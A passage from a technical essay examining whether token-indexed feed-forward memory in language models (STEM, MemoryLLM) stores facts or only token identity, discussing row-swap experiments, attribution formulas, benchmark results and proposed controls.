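| Row replaces gate | 1.14 billion | 34.12 | 36.91 | 49.10 |
| Row added to up-projection | 1.21 billion | 34.45 | 41.02 | 50.60 |
| STEM in half the layers | 1.85 billion | 40.00 | 46.68 | 54.20 |
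| STEM in all layers but the first | 3.25 billion | 39.61 | 44.53 | 53.43 |

Replacing the up-projection raises the average score, while replacing the gate lowers it. The difference is largest on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a sensible continuation of a passage. STEM scores 52.38 there and the version without a context-dependent gate scores 43.62, which fits the explanation. The variant that adds to the up-projection instead of replacing it does no better on average than STEM, so the context that W_u x supplied seems dispensable as long as the gate still has it.

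The pattern is different on the two knowledge benchmarks. With a third of the layers replaced, STEM scores below the ordinary model on OpenBookQA, and below hash layers and the version with the replaced gate on both benchmarks. The large gains appear only when STEM replaces half the layers. The average scores of the one-third variants differ only slightly and have no error bars, so I would not put much weight on their exact order.

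### The larger model

The larger test used the architecture of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and a trillion training tokens, again replacing a third of the feed-forward layers. STEM raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 55.82 to 56.63. Nearly all of the gain came from OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose from 39.84 to 45.90; the average of the other seven went from 58.10 to 58.16. After another 100 billion training tokens with more mathematics and code, STEM averaged 58.49 on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 57.50 for the baseline. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions where guessing gives 25, STEM scored 32.38 and the baseline 29.92.

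STEM has 6.75 billion parameters, of which 1.41 billion are active for any one token. The ordinary model has 1.50 billion, all of them active. The paper reports no comparison at this scale with an ordinary model of the same total size. When Roller and colleagues made that comparison for hash layers, a deeper ordinary model with as many parameters reached a lower perplexity, 22.72 against 23.16, though it needed more computation. The STEM results show that the tables add useful capacity with little computation, but not whether that capacity holds only facts or also spelling, grammar and style.

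How much of this does a single token own? The configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) gives Llama-3.2-1B 16 layers, 8,192 hidden units per feed-forward layer and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. One STEM table then holds 128,256 × 8,192 numbers, about 1.05 billion. Five tables added to the ordinary model's 1.50 billion come to 6.75 billion, which matches the published total and is about a third of 16 layers. So each token owns

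5 × 8,192 = 40,960 numbers

in the STEM tables, plus 2,048 in its input embedding and another 2,048 in its output vector. That is a small, identifiable set of parameters by any standard, about 0.0006 per cent of the model. But those 40,960 numbers act only through the gates and down-projections of the five layers, which contain about 168 million numbers that all tokens share.

Sadhukhan and colleagues also found that the rows of different tokens point in nearly perpendicular directions, much more so than the up-projection outputs of an ordinary layer. They hypothesize that this reduces interference and leaves more room for stored information. Random rows would also be nearly perpendicular, though, because two random vectors with 8,192 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in size. The result shows that training did not push the rows toward similar directions, which is compatible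 with a high capacity but isn't evidence of what information the rows store.

### Dividing a word's score among the entries of a row

STEM does make one kind of attribution exact. Write g for the gate values SiLU(W_g x) at some position, d_i for column i of W_d, and o_w for the output vector of a word w. The score of w is the dot product of o_w with the final hidden state. That state is a sum of updates, as *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sets out for Llama 2, so the part of the score that comes straight from one STEM layer is

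direct effect on w = Σ_i U[t]_i × g_i × c_{i,w}, where c_{i,w} = o_w · d_i

Each term is a row entry times a gate value times an output weight that all tokens share. With the gate fixed, the sum is linear in the row: doubling the row doubles the effect, and a row halfway between those of Spain and Germany has an effect halfway between theirs. (Llama also rescales the final hidden state before comparing it with the output vectors. The formula is exact if that scale is held fixed too.)

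This example uses invented numbers and a layer with only three hidden units. It assumes for now that the model produces its answer at the position of "Spain" itself.

| Unit | Row entry for "Spain" | Weight for "Madrid" | Weight for "euro" | Gate after "capital of" | Gate after "currency of" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

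After "The capital of", the row's effect on each word is

- Madrid: (2 × 1 × 2) + (3 × 0.1 × 0) + (−1 × 0.5 × 1) = 3.5
- euro: (2 × 1 × 0) + (3 × 0.1 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.1

After "The currency of", it is

- Madrid: (2 × 0.1 × 2) + (3 × 1 × 0) + (−1 × 0.5 × 1) = −0.1
- euro: (2 × 0.1 × 0) + (3 × 1 × 2) + (−1 × 0.5 × 1) = 5.5

The row is the same in both cases, so only the gate determines whether the layer favours the capital or the currency. Deleting the whole row would remove the support for both answers. Setting only its first entry to zero would cut the score of "Madrid" after "capital of" from 3.5 to −0.5 and leave the score of "euro" after "currency of" at 5.5. In this toy layer, a single entry behaves more like a stored fact than the whole row does. A real row might also have separate entries for separate relations, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

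The formula divides the score exactly between units, but any split within a unit is a matter of convention, because the 4 points that unit 1 gives to "Madrid" are a product. One could equally describe unit 1 as the place where "capital" is linked to "Madrid", with the row for "Spain" merely pointing to it.

An ordinary SwiGLU layer obeys the same formula, with entry i of W_u x in place of U[t]_i. In STEM, the first factor is a stored number tied to a known token and is the same in every sentence, whereas an ordinary layer computes it from the context. This makes it easier to compare prompts, or to change a parameter and predict the result. It helps less with working out what the row must contain. With the gate fixed, a layer of the 1B model maps 8,192 row entries to only 2,048 output numbers, so at least 6,144 independent changes to the row would leave its output in that context unchanged.

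### From "Spain" to "is"

The toy example was unrealistic because it took the answer at "Spain". In "The capital of Spain is", the model predicts "Madrid" at the last token, where it uses the row for "is". That row is the same whichever country the sentence names. At the position of "Spain", the formula gives the direct effect of the row for "Spain" on the prediction of the next word, which here is "is", so a row that raised the score of "Madrid" there would favor the wrong word.

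For the row to affect the answer, attention has to carry its output from "Spain" to "is". Suppose one attention head at "is" puts weight a on "Spain", and let M be the matrix through which that head passes on what it reads. The row's effect along this path is then

a × Σ_i U[t]_i × g_i × ( o_w · M d_i )

This has the same form as before, with one more shared matrix and one more factor that depends on context. It is linear in the row only if the attention weight a and the scaling before attention are held fixed. But a depends on how well the hidden state at "Spain" matches the head's query at "is", and the row has already contributed to that hidden state. Replacing the row may therefore change how strongly the model attends to "Spain" as well as the information it retrieves from there.

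Whatever the row adds at "Spain" also becomes part of the input to every later layer at that position, including the gates of later STEM layers and all three matrices of the ordinary feed-forward layers. One of those layers may turn "this is Spain" into "Madrid". The direct formula leaves out these indirect effects, so adding up the direct effects of the five rows doesn't give their total effect. Measuring the total requires changing the rows and running the model again.

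Word order also matters. In "Country: Spain. Capital:", the relation comes after the subject, so the gate and everything else the model computes at "Spain" are the same whether the next word is "Capital" or "Currency". The model then has to choose between Madrid and the euro at later positions, through the attention that reads from "Spain" and the layers that follow, and all of those weights are shared.

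## The STEM experiment that swaps Spain for Germany

STEM's claim about facts rests mainly on one kind of intervention, a swap of rows. It starts with a trained model and the prompt "The capital of Spain is". Sadhukhan and colleagues leave the text alone, so the model still reads the token "Spain" and begins with that token's usual input embedding. But in every STEM layer they replace the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" from the same table:

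U_ℓ[Spain] ← U_ℓ[Germany], for every STEM layer ℓ

All other parameters keep their values. The researchers then plot the four most probable next tokens for three runs: the unchanged model with the Spain prompt, the unchanged model with "The capital of Germany is", and the altered model with the Spain prompt. The swap moves probability from "Madrid" to "Berlin", and the resulting distribution closely matches the one for the Germany prompt. Restoring the old rows reverses the change. In the 1B model, such a swap overwrites five rows.

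Sadhukhan and colleagues give the full prompt for a longer demonstration on their project page. It asks for a concise factual paragraph about "the listed capital" and ends with "Country: Spain. Capital:". After the swap, the model writes about Berlin instead of Madrid. Because the instruction mentions a capital before "Spain" appears, the gate at "Spain" can already reflect that the prompt is about a capital. It couldn't if the prompt were only the last line, where "Capital" comes after "Spain".

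A whole paragraph adds less evidence beyond a single word than it seems to, because once the model has written "Berlin", that name is part of the text, with its own embedding and its own rows. Later sentences about government or climate can draw on those, so the swap may have directly changed only one word.

### Names of unequal length

Swapping rows one for one works only if both names have the same number of tokens. For other cases, Sadhukhan and colleagues describe four schemes. Suppose that "United States of America" takes up four tokens and "Czech Republic" two. Three of the schemes then fill the four positions as follows:

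| Scheme | Rows at the four positions |
| --- | --- |
| Padding | padding token, padding token, "Czech", "Republic" |
| Copying | "Czech", "Czech", "Republic", "Republic" |
| Averaging | the mean of the rows for "Czech" and "Republic", four times |

The researchers use subset selection when the new name is longer than the old one. To fit "United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland" into four positions, they keep the tokens they consider most representative and drop less informative ones, such as "of" and "and".

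Left padding worked slightly better than right padding. This makes sense if STEM, like ordinary models, gathers information about a subject at the last token of its name, because left padding puts a meaningful row there.

With the prompt "Country: United States of America. Capital:", the model writes about Prague when given the Czech rows and about London when given the British ones. When the researchers replace the rows for "United States" with the one for "California", it writes about Sacramento, although the word before the name is still "Country". The Prague paragraph uses the name "Czechia", which is in neither the prompt nor the inserted name. It also wrongly says that the Charles Bridge links the Old Town to the Jewish Ghetto and that Prague Castle is in the New Town. A model of this size may well make such mistakes even when the prompt names the Czech Republic. Without a paragraph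 generated from that prompt for comparison, we can't tell whether the swap made the text less accurate.

Averaging works in all of these cases, and the researchers call its results surprisingly good, though they give no figure. The averaged row discards word order, and half of it comes from "Republic", whose row is also used for the Dominican Republic. If a row were a precise list of facts, averaging it with another row should damage many of them. It would do less harm if the model needed only enough of the row to recognise the country. The results only hint at this, because halving every contribution could also leave the right capital as the top prediction.

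### The case for storage in the rows

The swap changes only the rows that the STEM layers look up for "Spain". The input embedding stays the same, as do the weights of all 16 attention layers and the 11 ordinary feed-forward layers in the 1B model. The gates in the five STEM layers still receive a hidden state that began as the embedding of "Spain". With only the rows swapped, the model answered "Berlin", with probabilities much like those for a prompt about Germany. If the other parts stored the association between Spain and Madrid and the rows only refined it, "Madrid" should have remained the most likely answer. If the rows worked only with the rest of their own token's computation, combining rows for "Germany" with gates computed from "Spain" should have produced nonsense.

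The rows also sit in feed-forward layers, the main source of a subject's attributes in ordinary models. The German rows may plausibly supply Berlin, the German language and the Rhine as associations. They would then be "localized knowledge stores", as the project page calls them.

The swap establishes part of this by showing that the rows contain information that differs between countries, that the rest of the model uses it, and that it outweighs the input embedding in these examples. If the rows contained only grammatical information, swapping them would be very unlikely to change the model's output from Madrid to Berlin.

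### Four swaps and no success rate

Sadhukhan and colleagues also say the swaps steer factual predictions "with high reliability and low collateral change". They support this with four swaps, from Spain to Germany and from the United States to the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and California. They chose the examples themselves, and all four are about capitals. They report no success rate over a set of facts and no specificity score.

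Measuring a success rate would take little compute. Fifty countries with single-token names give 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs, and each pair needs only one short run of the altered model. A success rate is more necessary here because a researcher can try padding, copying or averaging, or pick a subset of tokens by hand, and so gets several attempts at each example.

Even a high success rate might not mean much if the prompts were all alike. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues found that many editing methods score almost perfectly on the usual measures, but the edited models are still prone to producing the old fact. A demanding test of the swap would include prompts with other clues to the country, such as a mention of Catalonia or the Prado, and check whether the model goes back to answering Madrid.

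The claim of "low collateral change" holds for text that doesn't contain the token "Spain", but it is untested for other facts about Spain. The model never reads the altered rows when it processes text without that token, so its predictions are exactly the same as before. Prompts about France or Portugal, like the neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact, would therefore show no damage. The published pair is also a poor choice for testing other facts about Spain, since Spain and Germany share a currency and a continent. Asking about the official language would be a better check, as would swapping Spain for Japan.

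### The identity reading

A rival explanation is that the rows help identify the country, and shared weights in later layers supply its capital. Swapping the rows gives those weights information that points to Germany, so they produce "Berlin" instead of "Madrid". If so, the swap should change the model's answers to all questions about Spain at once, because the model is in effect processing a sentence about Germany. Rewriting the prompt as "The capital of Germany is" would have the same effect, but it wouldn't show that the word "Germany" contains the fact.

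Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the new country as the one the model should "behave as if it had seen instead". *TIDE*, a related design, aims to supply the model with "a context-free token identity". Both phrases fit a change of subject better than a change of fact, though neither shows what the rows contain.

*STAPLE* (Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper with several of the same authors, supports the identity reading more directly. It adds token-indexed rows to an ordinary pretrained model, keeping the up-projection and adding the token's row to its output. In one experiment, the researchers update a row so that 60 acts as 120, and the model gives the same answer as when they replace 60 with 120 in the question. They interpret this as a changed premise, but say it doesn't establish that such edits are reliable in general or that the model represents the fact in isolation.

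The number example is useful because the row for "60" could not contain the answer to an arbitrary question about 60. The model presumably works out its answer from the number in the question, so the row only needs to affect which number the model uses. The Spain swap has the same form, since a row is altered and the model gives an answer that fits the altered input, but in this case the row could contain the capital.

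### The same result in an ordinary model

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, obtained a very similar result in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer Google model without token-indexed memory. Each prompt listed five countries with their capitals and ended with a sixth country, for example "Q: France" followed by "A:". The researchers ran the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "France", copied the hidden state at "Japan" and pasted it over the one at "France" in the same layer. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then gave the capital of the substituted country (Tokyo in this example).

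Whether a swap changes the answer depends on the layer. In one example, pasting Japan over Russia gave "Tokyo" in every layer up to 21, but from layer 22 on the answer remained "Moscow". By then, the information needed for the answer had already moved from the country's position to later ones. If STEM has a similar cut-off, swapping rows in layers above it would not change the answer, whatever those rows contain.

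Pasting a whole hidden state is a more drastic change than the STEM swap, which leaves the input embedding and most layers in place. A second edit by Zahedi and colleagues is closer to the swap in this respect. For each word, they estimated the direction in the hidden state that, averaged over many texts, most increases the word's output score. They then removed the component along "France" at the country's position and added twice as much along "Japan", which changed the hidden state by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length. At layer 20, where the edit worked best, the model gave the new country's capital for 73 of 100 country pairs, while random changes of the same size never produced it.

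So in an ordinary model, too, a small edit that changes the country can outweigh everything else at that position that still comes from the original country. This weakens the strongest argument for storage in the rows, which was that the swapped rows determined the output even though so many other parts were unchanged. Zahedi and colleagues also built the edit from the direction for "Japan", not "Tokyo", which suggests that the layers above the edit supplied the capital. This is not conclusive, because the two directions may overlap.

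In a counterpart to the California example, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, without naming the state. Replacing the direction for "Texas" with the one for "California" at the token "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin", with a probability of 92 per cent, to "Sacramento", with 89 per cent. STEM may still work differently inside, but labelled rows clearly aren't needed to make a model answer "Sacramento" to a prompt about somewhere else.

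### How the swap does on the five tests

The swap doesn't test whether the rows for "Spain" are necessary for the answer "Madrid", because it replaces them instead of removing them. "Madrid" may lose only because the rows for "Germany" favour "Berlin" more strongly. Removal is awkward in STEM, since setting a row to zero wipes out the layer's entire feed-forward update at that position. Substituting an average of many tokens' rows would be less disruptive. If the model still answered "Madrid" with the averaged rows, the input embedding and the shared weights would be enough to recall the fact.

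STAPLE is better suited to this test. Its rows start at zero, and the ordinary up-projection still works when a row is zero. When the additional training begins, the model has already learned from 4 trillion tokens of text, so any facts it knows at that point are stored outside the rows. Later training could move some of them into the rows, and setting individual rows back to zero would be a clean way to check.

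The swap provides its strongest evidence for sufficiency, because the German rows produce the German answer when they replace Spain's. But they are still in the same model, whose shared weights also learned from every text about Germany. A stronger experiment would start with two copies of one trained STEM model. Researchers would train the first copy on text about an invented country whose name has its own token, then move only that token's rows into the second copy. If the second copy could name the country's capital, the rows would carry the fact. If it failed, the link between the country and its capital would probably be in the shared weights or the token's embedding.

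It is unknown whether the swap also changes the model's answers about other facts about Spain. Because the rows are tied to tokens, the model never reads the swapped ones when given prompts such as "Madrid is the capital of" or a question about "España". The altered model can therefore name Berlin as the capital of Spain in one prompt and still connect Madrid with Spain in the next.

Sadhukhan and colleagues don't report a baseline with the same intervention on an ordinary model. The Gemma experiments are the nearest substitute, but they use a larger model with different training and change the hidden state rather than only the feed-forward activations.

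### Controls that would separate the readings

Both readings predict "Berlin" when all the rows change. They make different predictions for more limited interventions:

| Intervention at "Spain" | If the rows hold separate facts | If the rows supply identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap only selected entries of the rows | The capital can change while the language stays Spanish | Capital and language change together |
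| Swap the rows of one STEM layer at a time | Different layers may affect different facts | All facts shift together |
| Swap the rows but hold the ordinary feed-forward updates at their old values | "Berlin" can still win | "Madrid" should recover |

The most important of these is changing the capital but not the language. The rows for Spain and Germany differ in up to 40,960 entries across five layers. Researchers could use one set of sentences to look for a small group of entries that changes the answer from Madrid to Berlin, then test that group on new sentences about both the capital and the language. Swapping in the whole row for Mexico should also change the capital and keep the language, but it would not be a substitute, because a model that treated the sentence as being about Mexico would give the same answers.

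A successful search still wouldn't be enough, since optimised edits can work at arbitrary places in a network. Running the same search in an ordinary model would show how much of the success comes from having labelled rows.

Swapping one layer at a time is easier. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the replacement for a single layer ℓ in their text, but the caption of the published result refers to every STEM layer, and they show no results for individual layers. Five layers allow only 31 combinations, so all of them could be tested. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* points out that edits in GPT-J work better when they are spread over layers 3 to 8. Facts could also be spread over the rows of several STEM layers, so a failed single-layer swap would not show that the fact is stored elsewhere.

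One control, adapted from causal tracing, holds the ordinary feed-forward updates fixed. Researchers would save what each ordinary feed-forward layer adds at "Spain" in the normal run, then swap the rows and force those layers to add the saved values again. If the model still predicted "Berlin", the rows would be influencing the answer without help from the ordinary feed-forward layers at that position. If it went back to predicting "Madrid", those layers would contain at least part of the link between country and capital. Attention could contribute in either case, so this control would only narrow down the link's location.

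The comparison with an ordinary model needs no new architecture, because the STEM researchers have already trained a 1B baseline on the same data. In the five layers that correspond to the STEM layers, one would record the up-projection's output at "Germany" and paste it in at "Spain", leaving everything else, including the gates, unchanged. Unlike a STEM row, that output depends on context, so a second version should use its average over many sentences containing "Germany". Sadhukhan and colleagues calculated such an average for each token in the STAPLE work, though for a different purpose.

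If the ordinary model kept answering "Madrid" where STEM switches to "Berlin", STEM would have concentrated more of the information about countries in parameters with a known label. That would help anyone trying to trace a prediction, even if the information were the country's identity rather than its capital.

### What nearly perpendicular rows show

The second piece of evidence is the low cosine similarity between the rows of different tokens. In the conference abstract, Sadhukhan and colleagues say this wide angular spread increases the capacity to store knowledge. In the longer January version, they also hypothesise that it allows "more precise and disentangled knowledge attribution".

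The argument about capacity is sound as far as it goes. Imagine a single matrix W that stores one value vector v_t for each token t, using a row r_t of length 1 as its address:

W = Σ_t v_t r_tᵀ

Reading the matrix with the row for "Spain" gives

W r_Spain = v_Spain + Σ_{t ≠ Spain} (r_t · r_Spain) v_t

The first term is what the matrix stores for Spain. The sum is interference from all other tokens, and each dot product in it is the cosine similarity between two rows. If the rows for Spain and Germany had a similarity of 0.5, half of Germany's value would be added to the result. At 0.02, a fiftieth would be. A STEM layer is more complicated because the gate rescales the entries first, but the benefit of separate addresses is similar. The researchers also examine the vectors after gating.

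According to notes on the conference paper by Sadhukhan and colleagues, 95 per cent of the similarities between rows are smaller in absolute value than about 0.026 to 0.033, depending on the layer. For random vectors with 8,192 entries, the corresponding value would be 1.96 / √8,192, or about 0.022. If the notes are accurate, the trained rows are slightly more alike than random vectors would be.

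More importantly, all of these similarities compare one token's row with another's. In the formula, v_Spain contains everything the matrix stores for Spain, including the capital, the language and perhaps which prepositions usually come before the name. Low interference from Germany means that little of Germany's information mixes with Spain's, but it doesn't separate the capital from the language within v_Spain.

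A small example makes this clearer. Let the row for "Spain" be (2, 3), where the first entry supports the capital and the second the currency. Let another token have the row (3, −2). The two rows are perpendicular, since 2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 0. Now rotate both by 45 degrees. They become roughly (−0.71, 3.54) and (3.54, 0.71), which are still perpendicular. But each entry of the new row for "Spain" is a mixture of the old capital and currency entries, so deleting either one would affect both facts. Rotation never changes cosine similarities, so they can't distinguish a table with separate facts from a table with mixed ones. (Rotating the rows of a trained STEM layer would change its output, because the gate acts on each entry separately. The example concerns only what the similarities can reveal.)

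Well-separated rows are also what we would expect if the rows were identity codes. Random serial numbers are easy to tell apart but contain no information about the things they label. The angular spread therefore fits the identity reading at least as well as it fits storage. Comparing related tokens might be more informative than sampling the whole vocabulary, where most pairs are unrelated. If the rows for countries shared a direction for "European" or "Spanish-speaking", that would suggest they contain attributes as well as an identity.

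The later work also suggests that extra capacity doesn't necessarily add factual knowledge. When Sadhukhan and colleagues increased the number of tables in STAPLE from 4 to 12, the model's scores on two programming benchmarks rose by about 1.8 points each, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test made up of exam questions, barely changed, from 51.27 to 51.21. A short warm-up on general web text did improve the MMLU score, so the rows can probably pick up some general knowledge.

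## MemoryLLM: feed-forward layers that see only the token

MemoryLLM keeps context out of all its feed-forward layers, whereas STEM still lets it in through the gates and through the ordinary layers in between. Ajay Jaiswal and six colleagues at Apple released *MemoryLLM* in February 2026, and the paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, the same year. Unlike STEM's designers, they mainly wanted feed-forward layers that people can interpret.

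Attention works as usual in MemoryLLM, but every feed-forward layer goes back to the token's original embedding, E[t], however deep in the network it sits:

hidden state after = hidden state before + attention update + F_ℓ(t)

F_ℓ(t) = W_d ( SiLU(W_g q) ⊙ (W_u q) ), where q is E[t] rescaled for layer ℓ

Each layer has its own three matrices, as in an ordinary SwiGLU layer. The only change is that the input depends on the token alone, so "Spain" gets the same 24 feed-forward updates after "capital of", after "currency of" and in a football report.

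The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer can only ever produce 128,256 different outputs. After training, one can compute them all and throw the feed-forward weights away. For the largest model, with 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the resulting table holds

128,256 × 24 × 2,048 ≈ 6.3 billion numbers

or 12.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The table can sit on a disk, and the model fetches the entries it needs. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits shrinks the table to 3.15 gigabytes and raises perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 24.35 to 24.44.

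### The token-key-value framework

In an ordinary model, the query compared with each key is a hidden state, which is why Geva and colleagues had to search training text to learn what a key responded to. In MemoryLLM the query is a token, so the search is unnecessary. Jaiswal and colleagues call their version of the key-value reading the token-key-value framework. For one token and one layer, it works like this:

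1. The model looks up the token's embedding and rescales it, which gives the query q.
2. Each memory cell i has a key k_i, its row of W_u, and a gate row g_i in W_g. Its coefficient is c_i = (k_i · q) × SiLU(g_i · q). The first factor measures how well the token matches the key, and the second strengthens or weakens the match.
3. Each cell also has a value v_i, its column of W_d. The layer's output is the weighted sum Σ_i c_i v_i.

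A layer of the largest model has 5,464 cells. Every coefficient depends only on the token, so "Spain" uses the same cells in every sentence, and anyone can make a complete list of the coefficients, about 700 million per layer.

That improves on the 2020 procedure, but only for the keys. A coefficient shows how strongly "Spain" activates a cell, not how the cell's value affects the answer. In the 2020 model, the values were hard to decode in the lower layers, and those layers seem to matter most in MemoryLLM. When Jaiswal and colleagues dropped the feed-forward outputs of one layer at a time, most of the damage came from the first few layers. Dropping a middle layer made little difference on any of eight tasks.

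### A label on the output

A STEM row consists of free parameters that belong to one token. The 49,152 numbers that MemoryLLM stores for "Spain" are instead computed from the 2,048 numbers in that token's embedding and about 805 million feed-forward weights that every token shares. The stored numbers are therefore specific to "Spain", but most of the parameters that produce them are no more tied to a particular token than those in an ordinary transformer.

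Training on a sentence about Portugal doesn't change the row for "Spain" in STEM, but in MemoryLLM it adjusts the shared matrices and so changes what the model will later store for "Spain". If that stored entry contains something about Madrid, removing the responsible weights would also alter the entries of other tokens.

Once the table is computed, its entries are separate, so one could overwrite the entry for "Spain" without changing the one for "Portugal", as in STEM. But training never wrote to these entries directly, so a successful edit would reveal little about where the model had kept the fact.

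A swap like the one from Spain to Germany would be more informative in MemoryLLM than in STEM. Suppose the model reads "Spain" with its usual embedding, but receives the stored vectors for "Germany" and answers "Berlin". In STEM, an ordinary feed-forward layer higher up might have turned "this is Germany" into "Berlin". MemoryLLM has no such layers, so either the stored vectors already point towards "Berlin" or attention makes the link.

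Attention weights can evidently hold much of what feed-forward weights usually hold. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) trained models with no feed-forward layers. Removing those layers raised prediction loss by 0.47 nats, but using the same number of parameters for extra attention layers reduced the increase to about 0.006. During training, the attention output matrices also took on the steady growth in complexity that the down-projections show in ordinary models. These models had at most 87 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

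### Exact shares, under a condition

MemoryLLM does allow a cleaner division of a prediction than STEM does. STEM's gates depend on context, whereas each stored vector in MemoryLLM is a constant, and after that only attention acts on it. If one holds the attention weights and the rescaling factors fixed, every later step is linear. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove this for a single attention layer, and stacking layers or adding constants doesn't change it. The score of a word w at the last position is then a plain sum:

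score of w = Σ_p Σ_ℓ o_w · P_{ℓ,p} F_ℓ(t_p) + the contribution of the embeddings

Here o_w is the output vector of w, p runs over the positions in the prompt, and the matrix P_{ℓ,p} collects all the routes by which attention carries a contribution from position p, layer ℓ, to the end. For "The capital of Spain is", the sum has 5 × 24 = 120 stored vectors and five embeddings. Each has a definite share of the score of "Madrid", which includes its indirect effects, whereas the formula for a STEM row covered only direct ones.

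As in STEM, replacing a vector would also change the attention weights that the formula holds fixed. A share credited to "Spain" still depends on P, which consists of shared attention matrices. A vector that only identified the country would get the same credit as one that contained its capital if attention converted both into the same score.

### Similar tokens use similar keys

To see how the memory is organised, Jaiswal and colleagues used K-means, a standard clustering method, to group tokens by their vectors of coefficients in the first layer. The groups made sense to a human reader, with punctuation marks, personal names and place names each clustering together. A numerical measure of clustering stayed high in all 24 layers, with a slight dip in the middle. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that this grouping could help with editing knowledge or suppressing toxic text by altering selected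 keys.

For editing a single token, the result points the other way. Suppose one wants to add a vector δ to the output for "Spain" by changing the down-projection. Let c(t) be the coefficient vector of token t. The simplest change is

W_new = W_d + δ c(Spain)ᵀ / |c(Spain)|²

which adds exactly δ for "Spain". For any other token, it adds

δ × ( c(Spain) · c(t) ) / |c(Spain)|²

In an invented layer with three cells, suppose "Spain" has the coefficients (4, 2, 0), "Portugal" (3, 3, 0) and "ibuprofen" (0, 0, 5). The edit for "Spain" then gives "Portugal" 18/20 of the same change, and "ibuprofen" none. The more tightly the coefficients of place names cluster, the more an edit to one country also changes the others. A better-chosen edit can reduce this side effect, as ROME's correction for common keys does, but is very unlikely to remove it for every other token. There are 128,256 coefficient vectors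 in a space of 5,464 dimensions, so a change that left all the other tokens unaffected would almost certainly have to be zero.

Because MemoryLLM's list of coefficients is complete, an editor could calculate beforehand how an edit would affect every other token's entry. In an ordinary model, a layer has too many possible inputs to list, so an editor can only test a sample of them.

The clusters may not reveal anything about stored knowledge. All 24 layers receive the same embedding, apart from rescaling. If the embeddings of place names are already close together, almost any smooth calculation will keep them close, including one with random keys. Comparing these clusters with clusters of the raw embeddings and of coefficients from untrained matrices would show how much the trained keys add.

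### Turning the feed-forward layers down

The main evidence about knowledge comes from a different experiment, in which Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied the output of every feed-forward layer by a factor α and lowered it from 1 to 0.5. They had already sorted eight tests into those expected to depend on recalling information stored in training and those expected to depend on reasoning. Performance fell much more on the recall tests, and they conclude that the feed-forward layers are "reservoirs of token-level parametric knowledge".

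Perplexity on Wikipedia text, one of the eight tests and counted towards recall, rose from 24.3 to 53.7. The table below shows the other seven, with all figures as percentages. The guessing rates are those listed by Ndubuaku and colleagues, except for BoolQ, where the rate is the share of questions with the more common answer, "yes", from Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*. The last column gives the drop as a share of the model's original lead over guessing.

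| Test | Sorted as | Guessing | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | Relative fall | Share of lead lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA | recall | 0 | 36.1 | 10.9 | 69.9 | 70 |
| "SiQA" (probably SciQ) | recall | 25 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 31.3 | 46 |
| ARC-Easy | recall | 25 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 75 |
| HellaSwag | reasoning | 25 | 37.2 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 35 |
| Winogrande | reasoning | 50 | 52.3 | 50.1 | 4.2 | 95 |
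| BoolQ | reasoning | 62 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 1.2 | no lead to lose |
| PIQA | reasoning | 50 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 3.1 | 11 |

Two of the four reasoning tests don't show that reasoning survived, because even the full-strength model showed almost no sign of being able to do them. Its scores had little room to fall. It scored 62.05 per cent on BoolQ, about what it would get by always answering "yes". On Winogrande, which asks which of two things a sentence refers to, it scored two points above chance. It lost nearly all of that margin at reduced strength, but the loss may be noise. The reported Winogrande score rose by two points when Jaiswal and colleagues rounded the stored table to 8 bits, which barely affected perplexity.

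HellaSwag and PIQA did start far enough above chance for a drop to show. HellaSwag lost about a third of its lead over guessing, not far from the 46 per cent for "SiQA". PIQA barely moved, and it is the only good evidence in the reasoning group. But PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work, which seems to require a fair amount of stored knowledge about objects and materials.

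One problem with the recall group is that LAMBADA, the test that fell furthest in relative terms, measures something close to the opposite of recalling a stored fact. It asks for the last word of a passage from a novel. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) kept only passages where people could guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence. In more than 80 per cent of these passages, the word has already occurred. They also chose unpublished novels so that general knowledge would be of little use.

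LAMBADA may also measure different things depending on how a model was trained. Among models that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained on synthetic reasoning text, those with feed-forward layers scored higher than those without, 13.4 per cent against 11.1. In a pair trained on web text, the attention-only model scored higher, 20.3 per cent against 18.1. They infer that models could predict the missing word from the passage alone when their training text resembled the passage. MemoryLLM was also trained on web text, the C4 corpus.

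The column headed "SiQA" is probably a misprint for SciQ, a set of science questions. MemoryLLM scores 78 per cent in that column, while the 1B models of Sadhukhan and colleagues score only about 44 per cent on SIQA, a test of social common sense. In *TIDE*, mostly by the same Apple researchers as MemoryLLM, an ordinary 1B model scores 86.9 per cent on SciQ, which is much closer. But SciQ supplies a passage containing the answer, as does BoolQ, which is in the reasoning group. If the column really is SIQA, social common sense is an odd choice for a test of stored facts.

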